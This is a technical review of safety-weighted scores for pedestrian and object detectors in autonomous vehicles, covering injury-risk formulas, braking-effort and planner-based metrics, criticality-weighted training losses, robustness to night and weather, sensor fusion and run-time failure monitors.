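Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, built a safety score around a similar model, which other researchers had fitted to French crashes. For impact speed V and the pedestrian's age A, the probabilities of death and of death or serious injury are:

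P(death) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), with x = −8.0941 + 0.0012V² + 0.0525A

P(death or serious injury) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)), with y = −2.9893 + 0.0013V² + 0.0286A

The paper doesn't give the unit of V, but only km/h produces sensible results here. If V were in metres per second, the risk of death or serious injury for a 40-year-old would barely change between 30 and 50 km/h, from 15 to 17 percent. With V in km/h, the formulas come close to the US curves for a 40-year-old hit by a vehicle of average height:

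| Outcome | 30 km/h | 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Death, EPSM | 0.7% | 4.8% |
| Death, US curve | 0.7% | 7.8% |
| Death or serious injury, EPSM | 34% | 80% |
| At least moderate injury, US curve | 39% | 77% |
| At least serious injury, US curve | 16% | 53% |

EPSM's "serious" injuries match the US curve for moderate injuries, probably because the French study counted people who went to hospital. Scores that use different injury definitions can't be compared directly.

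EPSM converts these probabilities into a severity between 0 and 1. If death is at least 50 percent likely, severity runs from 0.8 to 1. Otherwise, if death or serious injury is at least 50 percent likely, it runs from 0.4 to 0.8. If neither probability reaches 50 percent, it runs from 0 to 0.4, and according to the paper "no harming effects" are predicted for the pedestrian. The 40-year-old hit at 50 km/h has a severity of 0.64. At 30 km/h the severity is 0.27, which is in the range where no harm is predicted, although the formula gives a one-in-three chance of death or serious injury.

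The label is wrong, but the number is more reasonable than it looks. In both lower bands, the conversion equals 0.8 times the probability of death or serious injury, so a collision at 30 km/h counts 42 percent as much as one at 50 km/h. The conversion works less well at higher speeds. Between 60 and 70 km/h, the 40-year-old's risk of death nearly triples, from 16 to 47 percent, but severity rises only from 0.76 to 0.79.

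The way the weights depend on age is also questionable. At 50 km/h, severity is 0.73 for a 75-year-old but only 0.49 for a seven-year-old, so a detector is penalized less for missing the child than for missing an adult. The US study excluded children because their height changes how a vehicle strikes them, so its curves can't be used to check or correct the child's value. Detectors already miss children more often, and a score based on this formula would partly hide that.

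### A safety score of zero

An older score from the same research group uses four broad levels of severity. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, first presented it at a conference in 2020. Its starting point is the average of two ordinary measures of quality:

1. Accuracy is 1 minus the number of misses and false alarms divided by the number of objects present.
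2. Precision, in this score, is the mean IoU of the matched boxes, with stricter requirements for nearby objects.

The software then predicts the movement of the vehicle and of every missed object for slightly longer than the vehicle needs to brake. A missed object is critical if it comes closer than the safe distances of the RSS model. For each critical miss, the software estimates the impact speed from the type of collision and assigns a factor:

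| Expected result of the collision | Factor |
|---|---|
| Almost no effect | 0.9 |
| Minor injuries | 0.75 |
| Serious injuries | 0.5 |
| Probable death | 0 |

The lowest factor in a frame multiplies that frame's whole score. Another factor lowers the score more the longer objects go undetected after they become critical.

Volk and colleagues demonstrate this on a scene from the KITTI dataset with nine objects. The detector found five and produced no false alarms, so its recall was 56 percent and its precision 100 percent. Two of the four missed objects were critical, and one was a cyclist the vehicle would probably have killed. The factor was therefore 0, and so was the safety score. The researchers had raised the speeds in the recording to create this hypothetical collision.

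The zero prevents five correct detections from making up for one fatal miss, but it also removes all other information from the frame's score. A detector that missed only the cyclist would score the same in that frame as one that missed all nine objects. Averaging frame scores over a recording also weakens the effect. In a 30-second recording at ten frames a second, missing the cyclist for ten frames in a row would lower the average by no more than about 3 percent, although that one second can determine whether a car in city traffic stops in time.

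Faster R-CNN was one of three detectors the group scored on KITTI recordings, with all object classes combined. The misses and false alarms in this table follow from the published precision and recall:

| Detector | Misses per 100 objects | False alarms per 100 objects | mAP | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 27 | 53 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| YOLOv3 | 40 | 42 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| RRC | 27 | 12 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

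Faster R-CNN scored clearly higher than YOLOv3 on mAP but slightly lower on safety. False alarms explain this more simply than Volk and colleagues' conclusion that Faster R-CNN missed objects on a collision course or located them imprecisely. Misses and false alarms together come to 80 per 100 objects for Faster R-CNN and 82 for YOLOv3, so the first component of the safety score is almost equal for both before danger is taken into account.

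The comparison with RRC also indicates that a large part of what the score measures in this test is ordinary detection quality. RRC missed as many objects as Faster R-CNN but had 41 fewer false alarms per 100 objects. Since accuracy makes up half of the starting score, this alone could explain about 0.2 of the 0.23 difference in safety.

### EPSM and the order of its weights

EPSM replaces the four levels with the injury formulas and gives each object a weight w = c × I, where c is criticality and I is severity. For vehicles, criticality falls smoothly from about 1 when the time to collision is 1 second to about 0 when it is 4 seconds, with additions for near misses and for vehicles behind. For pedestrians, criticality is 1 inside a circle whose radius is the distance they would cover in four seconds at their current speed, or 5.6 m at 1.4 m/s.

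This circle is too small for a car at 50 km/h, which would reach a person 5.6 m ahead before its brakes took effect. The woman crossing 25 m ahead in the earlier example is outside the circle, even though the car could still avoid her. The paper gives no criticality for people outside the circle. If that criticality is 0, the score leaves out most of the misses that earlier detection could have made harmless. For a person standing still, the circle's radius is zero.

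The object score combines the weights as follows:

S = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …)/(16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

For the score to depend on the detector, w must be 0 for everyone it detects. The multipliers 16 and 4 are meant to give the worst misses more influence. That requires sorting the weights from largest to smallest, but the paper sorts them in increasing order, which applies the multipliers to the least important objects.

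The order makes a large difference. Suppose a detector misses one 40-year-old whom the car would hit at 50 km/h, and finds everyone else. Everyone in the scene has a criticality of 1:

| Critical people in the scene | Score, largest weight first | Score, in the printed order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

The mistake may be only in the text, since the published scores fall as low as 0.02, which the intended order produces more easily. But the intended order has a problem too. The score doubles when the detector finds 19 other people, although the missed person has the same 80 percent chance of death or serious injury in all three scenes. EPSM classifies a score of 0.73 as "good, low risk of bodywork damage".

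A final step combines the object score with a score for lane detection. The result is closer to the worse of the two. With perfect lane detection, an object score of 0.2 gives a combined score of 0.30, before some smaller adjustments.

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 4,995 frames from the 159 simulated accidents they also used to compare criticality measures. The mean F1 score was 0.97, the mean object score 0.70 and the mean combined score 0.55. In one scenario, the detector missed a car approaching from the left. As the two vehicles got closer, the object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

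That scenario shows reasonably well that F1 can stay high while a collision approaches. The averages, 0.97 and 0.70, are harder to interpret because they are on different scales and the lower one isn't necessarily more accurate. The misses also came from a statistical model of a lidar sensor, not a real detector. Each accident involved two vehicles, so the test provides little evidence about the pedestrian formulas.

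### Braking effort in place of injury

Another approach avoids predicting injuries and asks how hard the vehicle would have to brake. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate this for every frame of a miss and keep the highest value. For a person standing in the vehicle's path, the required deceleration is:

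a = v²/(2(R − vt))

Here v is the vehicle's speed, R is the distance to the person and t is the delay before braking, which the researchers set at 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, the results are:

| Distance when the miss ends | Braking required | Their category |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 2.1 m/s² | Moderate |
| 30 m | 3.7 m/s² | Moderate |
| 20 m | 6.1 m/s² | Imminent |
| 14 m | 9.8 m/s² | Imminent |
| 10 m | 16.5 m/s², capped at 10 | Imminent |

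This measure is useful because engineers can compare it with the deceleration that the brakes and road allow. If the available deceleration b is less than a, the vehicle hits the person at v√(1 − b/a). When the miss ends at 14 m, the impact speed is 27 km/h with braking at 7 m/s² and 35 km/h on a wet road with braking at 5 m/s². By EPSM's formula, a 40-year-old has a 29 percent chance of death or serious injury at the lower speed and a 44 percent chance at the higher. Kaul and colleagues don't calculate this injury risk, so their measure doesn't distinguish between missing a truck and missing a child.

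They scored three combinations of detector and tracker on two driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, but only for cars and trucks. Between 65 and 93 percent of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical event. This supports the idea that most errors require little of the vehicle, though the percentage depends on the thresholds.

Many of the remaining errors probably weren't dangerous either. The calculation includes any object that could conceivably reach the vehicle, and it doesn't use a map of the lanes. About 90 percent of the missed cars in nuScenes that counted as critical were outside the vehicle's path, half of them by more than 20 m. One of the three combinations missed 3,865 cars, of which 919 counted as critical. If the 90 percent figure applies to that combination, only about 90 of the 919 were in the vehicle's path.

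The measure can also be too low because it uses the recorded vehicle's speed. In one recording, the detector missed a car directly ahead for about 16 seconds, but the braking required never exceeded 2.4 m/s² because the driver had noticed the car and slowed down. A vehicle that relied on this detector might have kept its speed and hit the car.

*Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, whose combined weight came up earlier, leaves out injury as well. Its object criticality model gives each object three values from 0 to 1, for how close it is, how closely it will pass and how soon. The combined weight is:

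κ = 1 − (1 − κ_distance)(1 − κ_passing)(1 − κ_time)

Safety-weighted recall is roughly the share of the total weight that belongs to the pedestrians the detector found. A single high value is enough to make κ high. With limits of 50 m, 5 m and 4 seconds, the woman the car is about to hit and the man on the pavement it will safely pass both have a weight of 1.00, so missing either one lowers the recall by the same amount.

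### Changes in the vehicle's plan

A planner already takes account of lanes, speeds and distances, so researchers can use one to decide which errors matter. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, run a planner twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the detector's output. Their score, the planning KL-divergence (PKL), measures how much the two plans differ:

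PKL = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

The planner divides the area around the car into squares 0.3 m wide. For each square x, p is the probability that the car will be there when the planner is given the true objects, and q is the same probability when it is given the detected objects. The sum covers all squares at 16 moments over the next four seconds, and a perfect detector scores 0.

In a simplified case, the planner can only stop or drive on. If a woman is crossing, the planner gives stopping a probability of 90 percent when it has her position and 10 percent when the detector misses her. PKL is then 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log(1/9) = 1.76. If the detector misses a man on the pavement, the probability of stopping might fall from 10 to 8 percent, which gives a PKL of 0.003.

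If a false alarm on an empty road raises the probability of stopping from 10 to 90 percent, PKL is again 1.76. An error that causes needless braking therefore gets the same score as one that may kill someone, because the plan changes by the same amount. The planner also receives every object as a plain shape on a map, without a class, so it cannot directly distinguish a person from another object of the same size.

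To check PKL against human judgement, Philion and colleagues picked 75 scenes in which PKL and the standard nuScenes score differed on which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. People recruited online chose the same set as PKL in 79 percent of 730 responses. This is decent evidence that PKL reflects what people find alarming, but some comments suggested that respondents had misunderstood the task, and nobody compared either score with actual collisions.

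Later work found other gaps in PKL. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) reports that one detector had an average PKL of 0.77 overall but only 0.13 when the car was standing still, although its mAP hardly changed. A stationary car's plan is mostly to stay where it is, so missing a person in front of it has little effect on the plan until the car pulls away. The planner also had no route, so it couldn't account for which way the car would turn at a junction. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) proposes measuring the change in the planner's internal costs, which can be large even when the chosen path stays almost the same.

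Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) note in *Object criticality for safer navigation* that PKL measures how far a path departs from the one planned with perfect information, which doesn't establish whether the path is safe. When they kept every high-criticality detection regardless of its confidence, one detector found a bus it had otherwise missed. But its average PKL got slightly worse, from 79.0 to 81.4, because the change also added many false detections.

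All these scores take the misses directly from a recording. They treat the other parts of the sum, and false alarms, very differently:

| Score | Chance of collision after a miss | Severity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recall | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Volk and colleagues | Yes or no, from RSS distances | Four levels | All count equally |
| EPSM | Criticality from 0 to 1 | Injury formulas | Left out |
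| Object criticality model | Distance, passing distance and time | Left out | Weighted by criticality |
| Kaul and colleagues | Replaced by braking required | Left out | Separate score |
| PKL | Replaced by change of plan | Left out | Included through the plan |

### Do the scores predict collisions?

A direct test is to let a vehicle drive with the detector in a simulator and count the collisions. In this closed-loop testing, unlike in tests on recordings, a miss changes what the vehicle does next. If the detector misses a pedestrian for one second, the simulated vehicle keeps its speed for that second, and the simulator calculates whether it hits the pedestrian and at what speed.

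Running a real detector on rendered images is slow, and the images may not look realistic enough. A perception error model avoids both problems. It takes the true positions of everyone in the simulation and adds misses, false alarms and position errors at rates measured on real data. In a good model, errors depend on distance and on what hides a person, and they persist from one frame to the next. A model that drew each frame's miss independently would produce very few of the long runs of misses that cause crashes.

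Fitting the training data well isn't enough to make such a model trustworthy. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) reports that the planner behaved differently with models that fit the training data similarly well. Other researchers have constructed errors that look minor on standard measures but make a simulated planner fail.

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, carried out the most relevant comparison. They installed 16 lidar detectors in turn in the same simulated car, drove each along 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense traffic, and compared the number of collisions with several offline scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score predicted the collisions perfectly:

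| Offline score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|
| AP with closer objects weighted more heavily | 0.955 |
| nuScenes score | 0.907 |
| AP | 0.903 |
| Average difference between planned paths | 0.770 |
| Difference between the paths' end points | 0.653 |

Ordinary AP predicted collisions well, and a simple weighting by distance did better. The two planner-based scores did worst, despite being closest to the driving task. They are similar to PKL but not identical, so the result gives reason to doubt PKL but doesn't test it directly.

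The differences between the scores are less certain than they look in the table. With 16 detectors, the 95 percent range for AP's correlation is roughly 0.74 to 0.97, and for the distance-weighted version it is 0.87 to 0.98. These ranges are probably too narrow, because the 16 detectors were eight designs, each tested halfway through training and at the end. Including half-trained detectors also makes prediction easier than it would be among good detectors alone, because almost any score can separate a poor detector from a good one.

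Schreier and colleagues also calculated the offline scores from the same simulated drives that produced the collisions. A score from a separate recording, in which somebody else drove safely, would probably predict collisions less well. They note that all their tests used one planner, and another planner might react to different errors.

The study counted all collisions together, whether the car hit a person or another vehicle and whether it was travelling at 5 or 50 km/h. It didn't include EPSM, the object criticality model, the braking measure or the scores by Volk and colleagues. Ceccarelli and Montecchi write that there is little evidence so far that knowing an object's relevance makes driving safer, and Kaul and colleagues say their measures don't replace closed-loop validation.

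A convincing test for pedestrians would run real detectors, or error models fitted to them, in many simulated crossings. It would record the impact speed of each collision, convert that into a probability of serious injury, and check which offline score best predicted the expected number of serious injuries. Until someone does this, the case for injury weights rests on the plausible argument that fast collisions with people should count for more.

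### Chosen parameters, hidden deaths and false alarms

A common objection is that the scores depend on numbers somebody picked. The object criticality model has three limits, and its developers tried 1,500 combinations of them on nine detectors. The ranking of the detectors differed from AP's for 567 combinations when a match allowed an error of up to 0.5 m, and for 1,425 when it allowed up to 4 m. A developer who wanted to favour a particular detector could often find settings to do it. The labels are also a choice. Volk and colleagues call a score of 0.5 "good", but in EPSM it is "bad".

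Ordinary scores also depend on choices, such as the IoU threshold of 0.5, the 50-pixel limit and counting every person equally. A better response to the objection is to publish results for a range of settings and trust only the conclusions that hold in all of them. In the 0.5 m test, the two camera-only detectors came last in all 1,500 rankings, so that result is robust. The leading detectors were often separated by less than 0.01, so their order is not robust.

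A second objection is that an average can hide a miss that could kill someone. EPSM's score of 0.73 in a crowded scene is one example, and any average over thousands of frames has the same effect. Scoring only the worst miss doesn't solve the problem. In the results from Kaul and colleagues, the worst miss reached the cap of 10 m/s² for every combination of detector, dataset and class, so it couldn't distinguish between them. Counting the misses above each of several levels of harm would keep the rare severe cases visible and still allow comparisons.

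Adding up harm person by person can also go wrong when braking for one person would protect another. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two objects that each justify hard braking. If the detector misses one, the vehicle still brakes for the other, but if it misses both, it may not brake at all. The harm from missing two people who walk side by side is therefore not the sum of the harms from missing each one alone. A score that treats each person independently overstates the harm of the first miss and understates that of the second. Closed-loop simulation accounts for this automatically.

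The third objection is that EPSM's object score and safety-weighted recall on its own don't penalize false alarms, so a detector could score perfectly by drawing boxes everywhere, even though no vehicle could drive with that output. But when a single score includes false alarms, they can outweigh the misses, as the KITTI results for Faster R-CNN suggest.

Kaul and colleagues keep the two apart. For false alarms, they add up the speed the vehicle would lose by braking for objects that aren't there. On nuScenes, two of their combinations compare like this for cars:

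| Combination | Total braking required by misses | Total speed lost to false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT (lidar) | 7,550 m/s² | 60,242 m/s |
| BEVFusion (lidar and camera) | 9,766 m/s² | 4,723 m/s |

BEVFusion's misses require 29 percent more braking than the other detector's, but its false alarms cause less than a tenth of the speed loss. These figures don't show which detector is safer, because both ran at a confidence threshold of 0.1, which can be strict for one detector and lenient for another. A fair comparison would adjust the thresholds until false alarms caused the same speed loss for both vehicles, and then compare the harm from the remaining misses.

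## Training and operating detectors to avoid dangerous misses

Engineers can reduce misses without retraining a detector, by lowering the confidence threshold. How far to lower it depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose a box has a probability p of surrounding a real person. If the vehicle ignores the box, the expected cost is p × C_m, where C_m is the cost of a miss. If it responds, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_f, where C_f is the cost of a false alarm. Responding is cheaper when:

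p > C_f/(C_f + C_m)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent. It falls to 9 percent if a miss is ten times as harmful, and to about 1 percent if a miss is a hundred times as harmful.

A single threshold for the whole image is crude because C_m depends on where the person is. In the earlier example of two detectors, half of the misses of people crossing led to a collision, but only 1 in 10,000 misses of people on the pavement did. If missing someone who is crossing is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, missing someone on the pavement is a fiftieth as harmful as a false alarm. The thresholds are then 1 percent in the road and 98 percent on the pavement.

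### When a score of 0.01 isn't a 1 percent chance

The rule needs a probability, and Faster R-CNN's scores are poor estimates of one. Its average calibration error was 0.20 on clear days and 0.28 in rain, at least twenty times the 1 percent threshold. Suppose it produces 1,000 boxes with scores near 0.02. If the scores were accurate, about 20 of the boxes would contain people. If only two do, the vehicle responds to 998 false alarms, or 499 for each person, although the engineers had accepted only 100. Scores that are too low are more dangerous. If one in 20 of the boxes scored 0.005 at night contains a person, the software discards boxes it should act on.

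Engineers can correct the detector's confidence scores by measuring how often boxes with each score are right and using that frequency instead. This takes a lot of data at low scores, because estimating a rate of 1 percent to within about 0.2 percentage points requires about 10,000 boxes. A correction measured on clear days may also be wrong in rain.

A lower threshold also can't recover a person who has no box, for example because Faster R-CNN's first stage didn't pass on a proposal for them. In a night scene that Mahin and colleagues show, the detector found a nearby vehicle but missed pedestrians and buses around it.

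### What needless braking costs

The main danger of braking for a false alarm is a collision from behind. Suppose a vehicle at 50 km/h brakes to a stop at 7 m/s², with a driver following one second behind. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, their car hits the vehicle at about 35 km/h. False alarms also create danger indirectly, since they led Uber to delay emergency braking.

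Slowing gently is much less disruptive than braking hard. Slowing at 2 m/s² for one second takes a vehicle from 50 to 43 km/h, which a driver behind can easily match. It also reduces the distance then needed to stop, from 21 m to 16 m. Engineers can therefore set a low threshold for slowing gently and a higher one for hard braking. The vehicle would then slow slightly for a doubtful box while it waits for the next few frames.

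### Putting criticality into the training loss

Training can change the scores themselves. Faster R-CNN's loss takes no account of danger. Lyssenko and colleagues designed one that gives people in danger more weight, and tried it on two single-stage detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS. Both normally use the focal loss, which for a person with score p is:

FL = −α(1 − p)^γ log p

Here α is a constant and γ is usually 2. The factor (1 − p)^γ shrinks the loss for people who already score highly, so training concentrates on difficult cases. The safety-adapted version subtracts the person's criticality κ, a number from 0 to 1, from the exponent:

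FL_κ = −α(1 − p)^(γ − κ) log p

If κ is 0, the loss doesn't change. If κ is 1 and the detector gives the person a score of 0.5, the factor rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and the loss doubles. κ combines distance and time to collision, and the training software calculates it from annotated positions, speeds and a lane map. The detector doesn't need any of these on the road.

The change helps less for people the detector overlooks completely. Training adjusts a score according to the slope of the loss, not its value. For a person with κ = 1, the slope with respect to the network's raw output is 42 percent steeper than with the ordinary focal loss at a score of 0.5, but 8 percent shallower at a score of 0.1. The new loss still raises very low scores more strongly than scores around 0.5, but its increase over the ordinary focal loss is largest around 0.5.

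Lyssenko and colleagues first trained both detectors on a related image collection, then for about four passes on front-camera images from nuScenes. They counted a pedestrian as critical if a collision was possible within 1.7 seconds and the person was within 20 m. Only 159 pedestrians in the test images, about 2 percent, met both conditions. The miss counts below follow from the published recall:

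| Training loss | RetinaNet: critical people missed | RetinaNet: precision | FCOS: critical people missed | FCOS: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary focal loss, γ = 2 | 19 | 78.2% | 13 | 31.6% |
| γ = 1 for everyone | 16 | 83.0% | 27 | 32.0% |
| Safety-adapted | 15 | 77.8% | 8 | 32.2% |
| Safety-adapted, distance only | 15 | 72.1% | 8 | 29.1% |
| Safety-adapted, time to collision only | 13 | 74.1% | 12 | 31.5% |

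The safety-adapted loss prevented four critical misses with RetinaNet and five with FCOS. These numbers are small, and some of the 159 pedestrians may be the same person in successive frames. For RetinaNet, lowering the exponent for all pedestrians worked almost as well and gave better precision, so criticality may have contributed little. The evidence that criticality helped is stronger for FCOS, where lowering the exponent for all pedestrians doubled the critical misses. Using distance alone prevented as many critical misses as using the full criticality measure, but with somewhat lower precision.

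Recall for non-critical people fell from 44.1 to 43.3 percent with RetinaNet and from 64.9 to 64.4 percent with FCOS. If those figures cover all of the roughly 6,400 non-critical people, RetinaNet missed about 50 more of them and FCOS about 30 more. The method is meant to accept more misses of distant people in exchange for fewer misses of critical ones. The drop in FCOS's AP for the largest boxes, from 61.5 to 59.4 percent, is more worrying because those boxes mostly belong to people close to the car.

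Faster R-CNN's classification loss has no exponent to reduce, but engineers could multiply each person's term by a weight such as 1 + κ. This would also increase the gradient for people with very low scores. The weight would need to be applied in both stages, since either can miss a person.

### A 2026 successor that corrects the near side of a box

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, scored box positions during training with a modified IoU that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the vehicle. In their stronger setting, a point's weight is the ratio of the distance to the object's centre to the distance to that point, raised to the fourth power. For an object centred 10 m away, a point at 9 m counts 1.5 times as much as the centre, and a point at 11 m counts 0.7 times as much. A box that starts too far away therefore loses more of its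 score than one that starts too close.

They added this to the training of SparseDrive, a network that plans a path from camera images. Averaged over ten training runs, the share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111 to 0.078 percent. The standard nuScenes detection score fell from 52.4 to 51.5 percent, and tracking also got slightly worse.

The reduction of nearly 30 percent amounts to only about two frames per run on the nuScenes test set, which has about 6,000 frames. The test also used recorded drives, in which other road users can't react to the planned path. The new loss mainly improves existing boxes, so it helps little when the detector misses a pedestrian entirely.

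### Adapting Faster R-CNN to a known new condition

Weighting critical people doesn't help much if darkness or fog removes the patterns the network relies on. Domain-adaptive Faster R-CNN, an early method from 2018 for addressing this problem, trains on labelled images from familiar conditions and unlabelled images from new ones. Two extra classifiers predict which set an image or a single proposal came from, and training adjusts the detector's features to make those predictions fail. If the features no longer show whether a scene is clear or foggy, what the detector learned in clear weather should also work in fog.

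This saves the work of labelling but still requires images of the new condition. Wang and colleagues point out that developers often don't have them. In many recent studies, researchers therefore train detectors on one condition, usually clear days, and test them on others.

### Training on clear days for conditions not in the data

Lee and colleagues train two copies of Faster R-CNN. The first, the teacher, learns from clear daytime images and then stays fixed. The second, the student, receives the same images after software has shrunk them to between 60 and 100 percent of their size and added one of 15 kinds of damage, such as blur or noise. The student learns to find the objects and also to produce the same features as the teacher, both across the whole image and inside each annotated box. In effect, it learns what a blurred person would have looked like in a sharp image. These are the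 AP scores for people:

| Test images | Ordinary Faster R-CNN | With teacher and student |
|---|---|---|
| Clear night | 43.6% | 55.2% |
| Fog by day | 35.1% | 42.9% |
| Rain at dusk | 24.2% | 40.4% |
| Rain at night | about 9% | 17.2% |

Over all seven object classes, the mean score for the four new conditions rose from 27.2 to 38.3 percent. Damaged and shrunken images alone raised it to 30.9 percent, so copying the teacher's features accounted for most of the gain. The score on clear days also rose, from 54.9 to 62.7 percent, so the gap between clear days and the new conditions narrowed only from 27.7 to 24.4 points. Much of the gain therefore came from the detector improving in general.

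Lee and colleagues describe the 15 kinds of damage as independent of the test conditions, but the standard set of 15 includes artificial fog, so fog wasn't entirely new to the student. This earlier exposure to fog can't explain the overall result, because the gain for people was larger in darkness and in rain at dusk than in fog.

Wang and colleagues alter training images in a different way. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves. The strengths of the waves (amplitudes) mostly carry brightness and texture, while their positions (phases) mostly carry shapes. The software mixes the amplitudes of two training images and keeps the phases of one, which changes the look of a street but leaves its outlines in place. Both images come from clear days, so mixing them can't reproduce the look of a wet road at night. The method also uses written descriptions such as "a photo in rainy dusk conditions"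 to guide training, so developers have to know which conditions to describe.

### Networks trained on far more varied images

The strongest recent methods start from a vision foundation model, a large network trained on a very broad collection of images. *GIFT* (2026) includes a useful baseline that combines Faster R-CNN's detection stages with a foundation model called DINOv2, whose settings stay fixed. Each detector learned from street scenes and was then tested on artificially damaged versions:

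| Test images | Ordinary Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 42.2% | 44.0% |
| Fog | 29.8% | 39.5% |
| Motion blur | 18.3% | 33.1% |
| Snow | 2.2% | 25.2% |
| Average of 15 kinds of damage | 15.4% | 29.3% |

The score on undamaged images barely changed, so the improvement is mostly in robustness. This makes it better evidence about robustness than a method that raises every score. DINOv2 was probably trained on images of many kinds of weather, which suggests that varied data matters more than sophisticated training methods applied to clear-weather images. DINOv2 is also a very large network, so it may be too slow for a vehicle, which has to process each frame within a fraction of a second.

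Rain at night remains the hardest condition. *Prototype-Anchored Generalized Manifold Regression for Unknown-Domain Object Detection* (2026) reports 28.1 percent there, up from 24.5 percent for an earlier method. The detector in *RT-SDGOD* (2026), designed to run in real time, gained most in rain at night, 5.5 points over its baseline. It averaged 54.4 percent over five conditions, including the clear days it trained on.

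These benchmarks don't allow training on images from the test conditions, but developers of real vehicles can use such images. Braun and colleagues found that training on night images removed nearly four fifths of Faster R-CNN's night-time loss. A developer who expects a vehicle to drive on wet nights should record training images on wet nights, and use these methods for conditions too rare to record.

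The extra errors in new conditions are mostly misses. In *VFM4SDG*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) added increasingly strong artificial weather to 2,000 images and counted a transformer detector's errors. Misses rose steadily, while false alarms and confusion between classes stayed low or fell. In night tests by Mahin and colleagues, Faster R-CNN also found fewer people and raised fewer false alarms, so a drop in false alarms does not show that a detector works well in the dark.

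### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the heat that people give off, so it works without light. Li, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Illumination-aware Faster R-CNN for Robust Multispectral Pedestrian Detection*, combined one with a colour camera. Their detector finds proposals from both images, and two networks then score each proposal, one from the colour image and one from the thermal image. A third, very small network estimates from the colour image how well lit the scene is, as a value v between 0 and 1. The colour score has the weight:

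w = v/(1 + a·e^(−(v − 0.5)/b))

The thermal score is weighted by 1 − w, and a and b are learned in training. At the starting values a = 0.1 and b = 1, the colour image gets a weight of only 0.09 in a dark scene with v = 0.1. If the detector then scores a woman 0.1 in the colour image and 0.9 in the thermal image, her combined score is 0.83. A plain average would be 0.50, which is a common threshold.

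They tested the detector on KAIST, a collection of paired images from a car's roof. The figures are log-average miss rates for day and night together:

| Input | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Colour only | 34.6% |
| Thermal only | 22.7% |
| Both, best simple combination | 17.4% |
| Both, weighted by illumination | 15.7% |

Most of the benefit came from adding the thermal camera. With the rest of the detector unchanged, weighting by illumination improved on plain averaging by only 0.67 points. At night, the weighted detector's miss rate was about 18.2 percent, and thermal images alone did better. A second sensor can therefore make detection worse if the detector relies on it in the wrong conditions, as it did here with colour images at night. People also stand out less in thermal images when the street is about as warm as they are.

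### Lidar, radar and roadside sensors

Lidar and radar send out their own signals, so darkness barely affects them. Liao and colleagues compared one detector design with different sensors on a German dataset, counting only objects at least partly visible to the car's camera. The mAP was 28.6 percent with the camera alone, 57.0 percent with lidar alone and 61.9 percent with both. Lidar therefore contributed far more than the camera to locating objects in three dimensions. The figures cover all object classes and don't separate day from night, so they don't show how often the detector misses pedestrians in the dark.

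Distance limits lidar too. A lidar with beams 0.4 degrees apart vertically and 0.2 degrees apart horizontally gets about 14 points from a person 1.75 m tall and 0.5 m wide at 50 m, but only about 4 at 100 m. Raw radar output contains many stray points. According to *SAFERad* (2025), filtering them out can also delete points that belong to real objects. The paper proposes identifying the points in the path the vehicle is about to take and protecting them from the filter.

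A second sensor helps more when it detects the people the first one misses. If a camera misses 40 percent of people at night and lidar misses 10 percent, 4 percent of people go undetected by both when the sensors' errors are independent. That share rises to 10 percent if everyone lidar misses is behind a parked car, where the camera can't find them either.

Roadside sensors can help detect people behind cars. When Liao and colleagues added roadside cameras and lidar, the mAP for camera and lidar together rose from 61.9 to 71.1 percent. The test excluded objects completely hidden from the car, where roadside sensors could help most. The combined system also tended to place objects slightly too far from the car, which would delay braking.

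### Monitors that estimate when the detector is failing

A run-time monitor is a separate program that estimates, frame by frame, whether the detector has missed something, so that the vehicle can slow down. Checking for low confidence scores can fail because the detector may produce no box, and therefore no score, for a person it misses. Most recent monitors instead examine the detector's internal features. A hazy or cluttered scene can affect these features even if no box surrounds the person.

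Researchers often rate monitors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen frame with a miss gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen frame without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, tested a monitor on Faster R-CNN. This monitor averages the features of four layers over the whole image and learns how much weight to give each layer. Its AUROC on KITTI was 0.84, compared with 0.74 for a monitor that used only confidence scores. On the more varied BDD100K, the figures were 0.72 and 0.70.

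On BDD100K, Keser and Knoll's monitor failed to flag only 3.1 percent of the frames with a miss, but they don't report how often it raised an alarm when nothing was missing. Its F1 score was 0.81. If two thirds of the frames contained a miss, a monitor that raised an alarm on every frame would score 0.80. They also counted any undetected vehicle or person as a miss, including distant ones, so the result is weak evidence of how well the monitor catches misses that endanger pedestrians.

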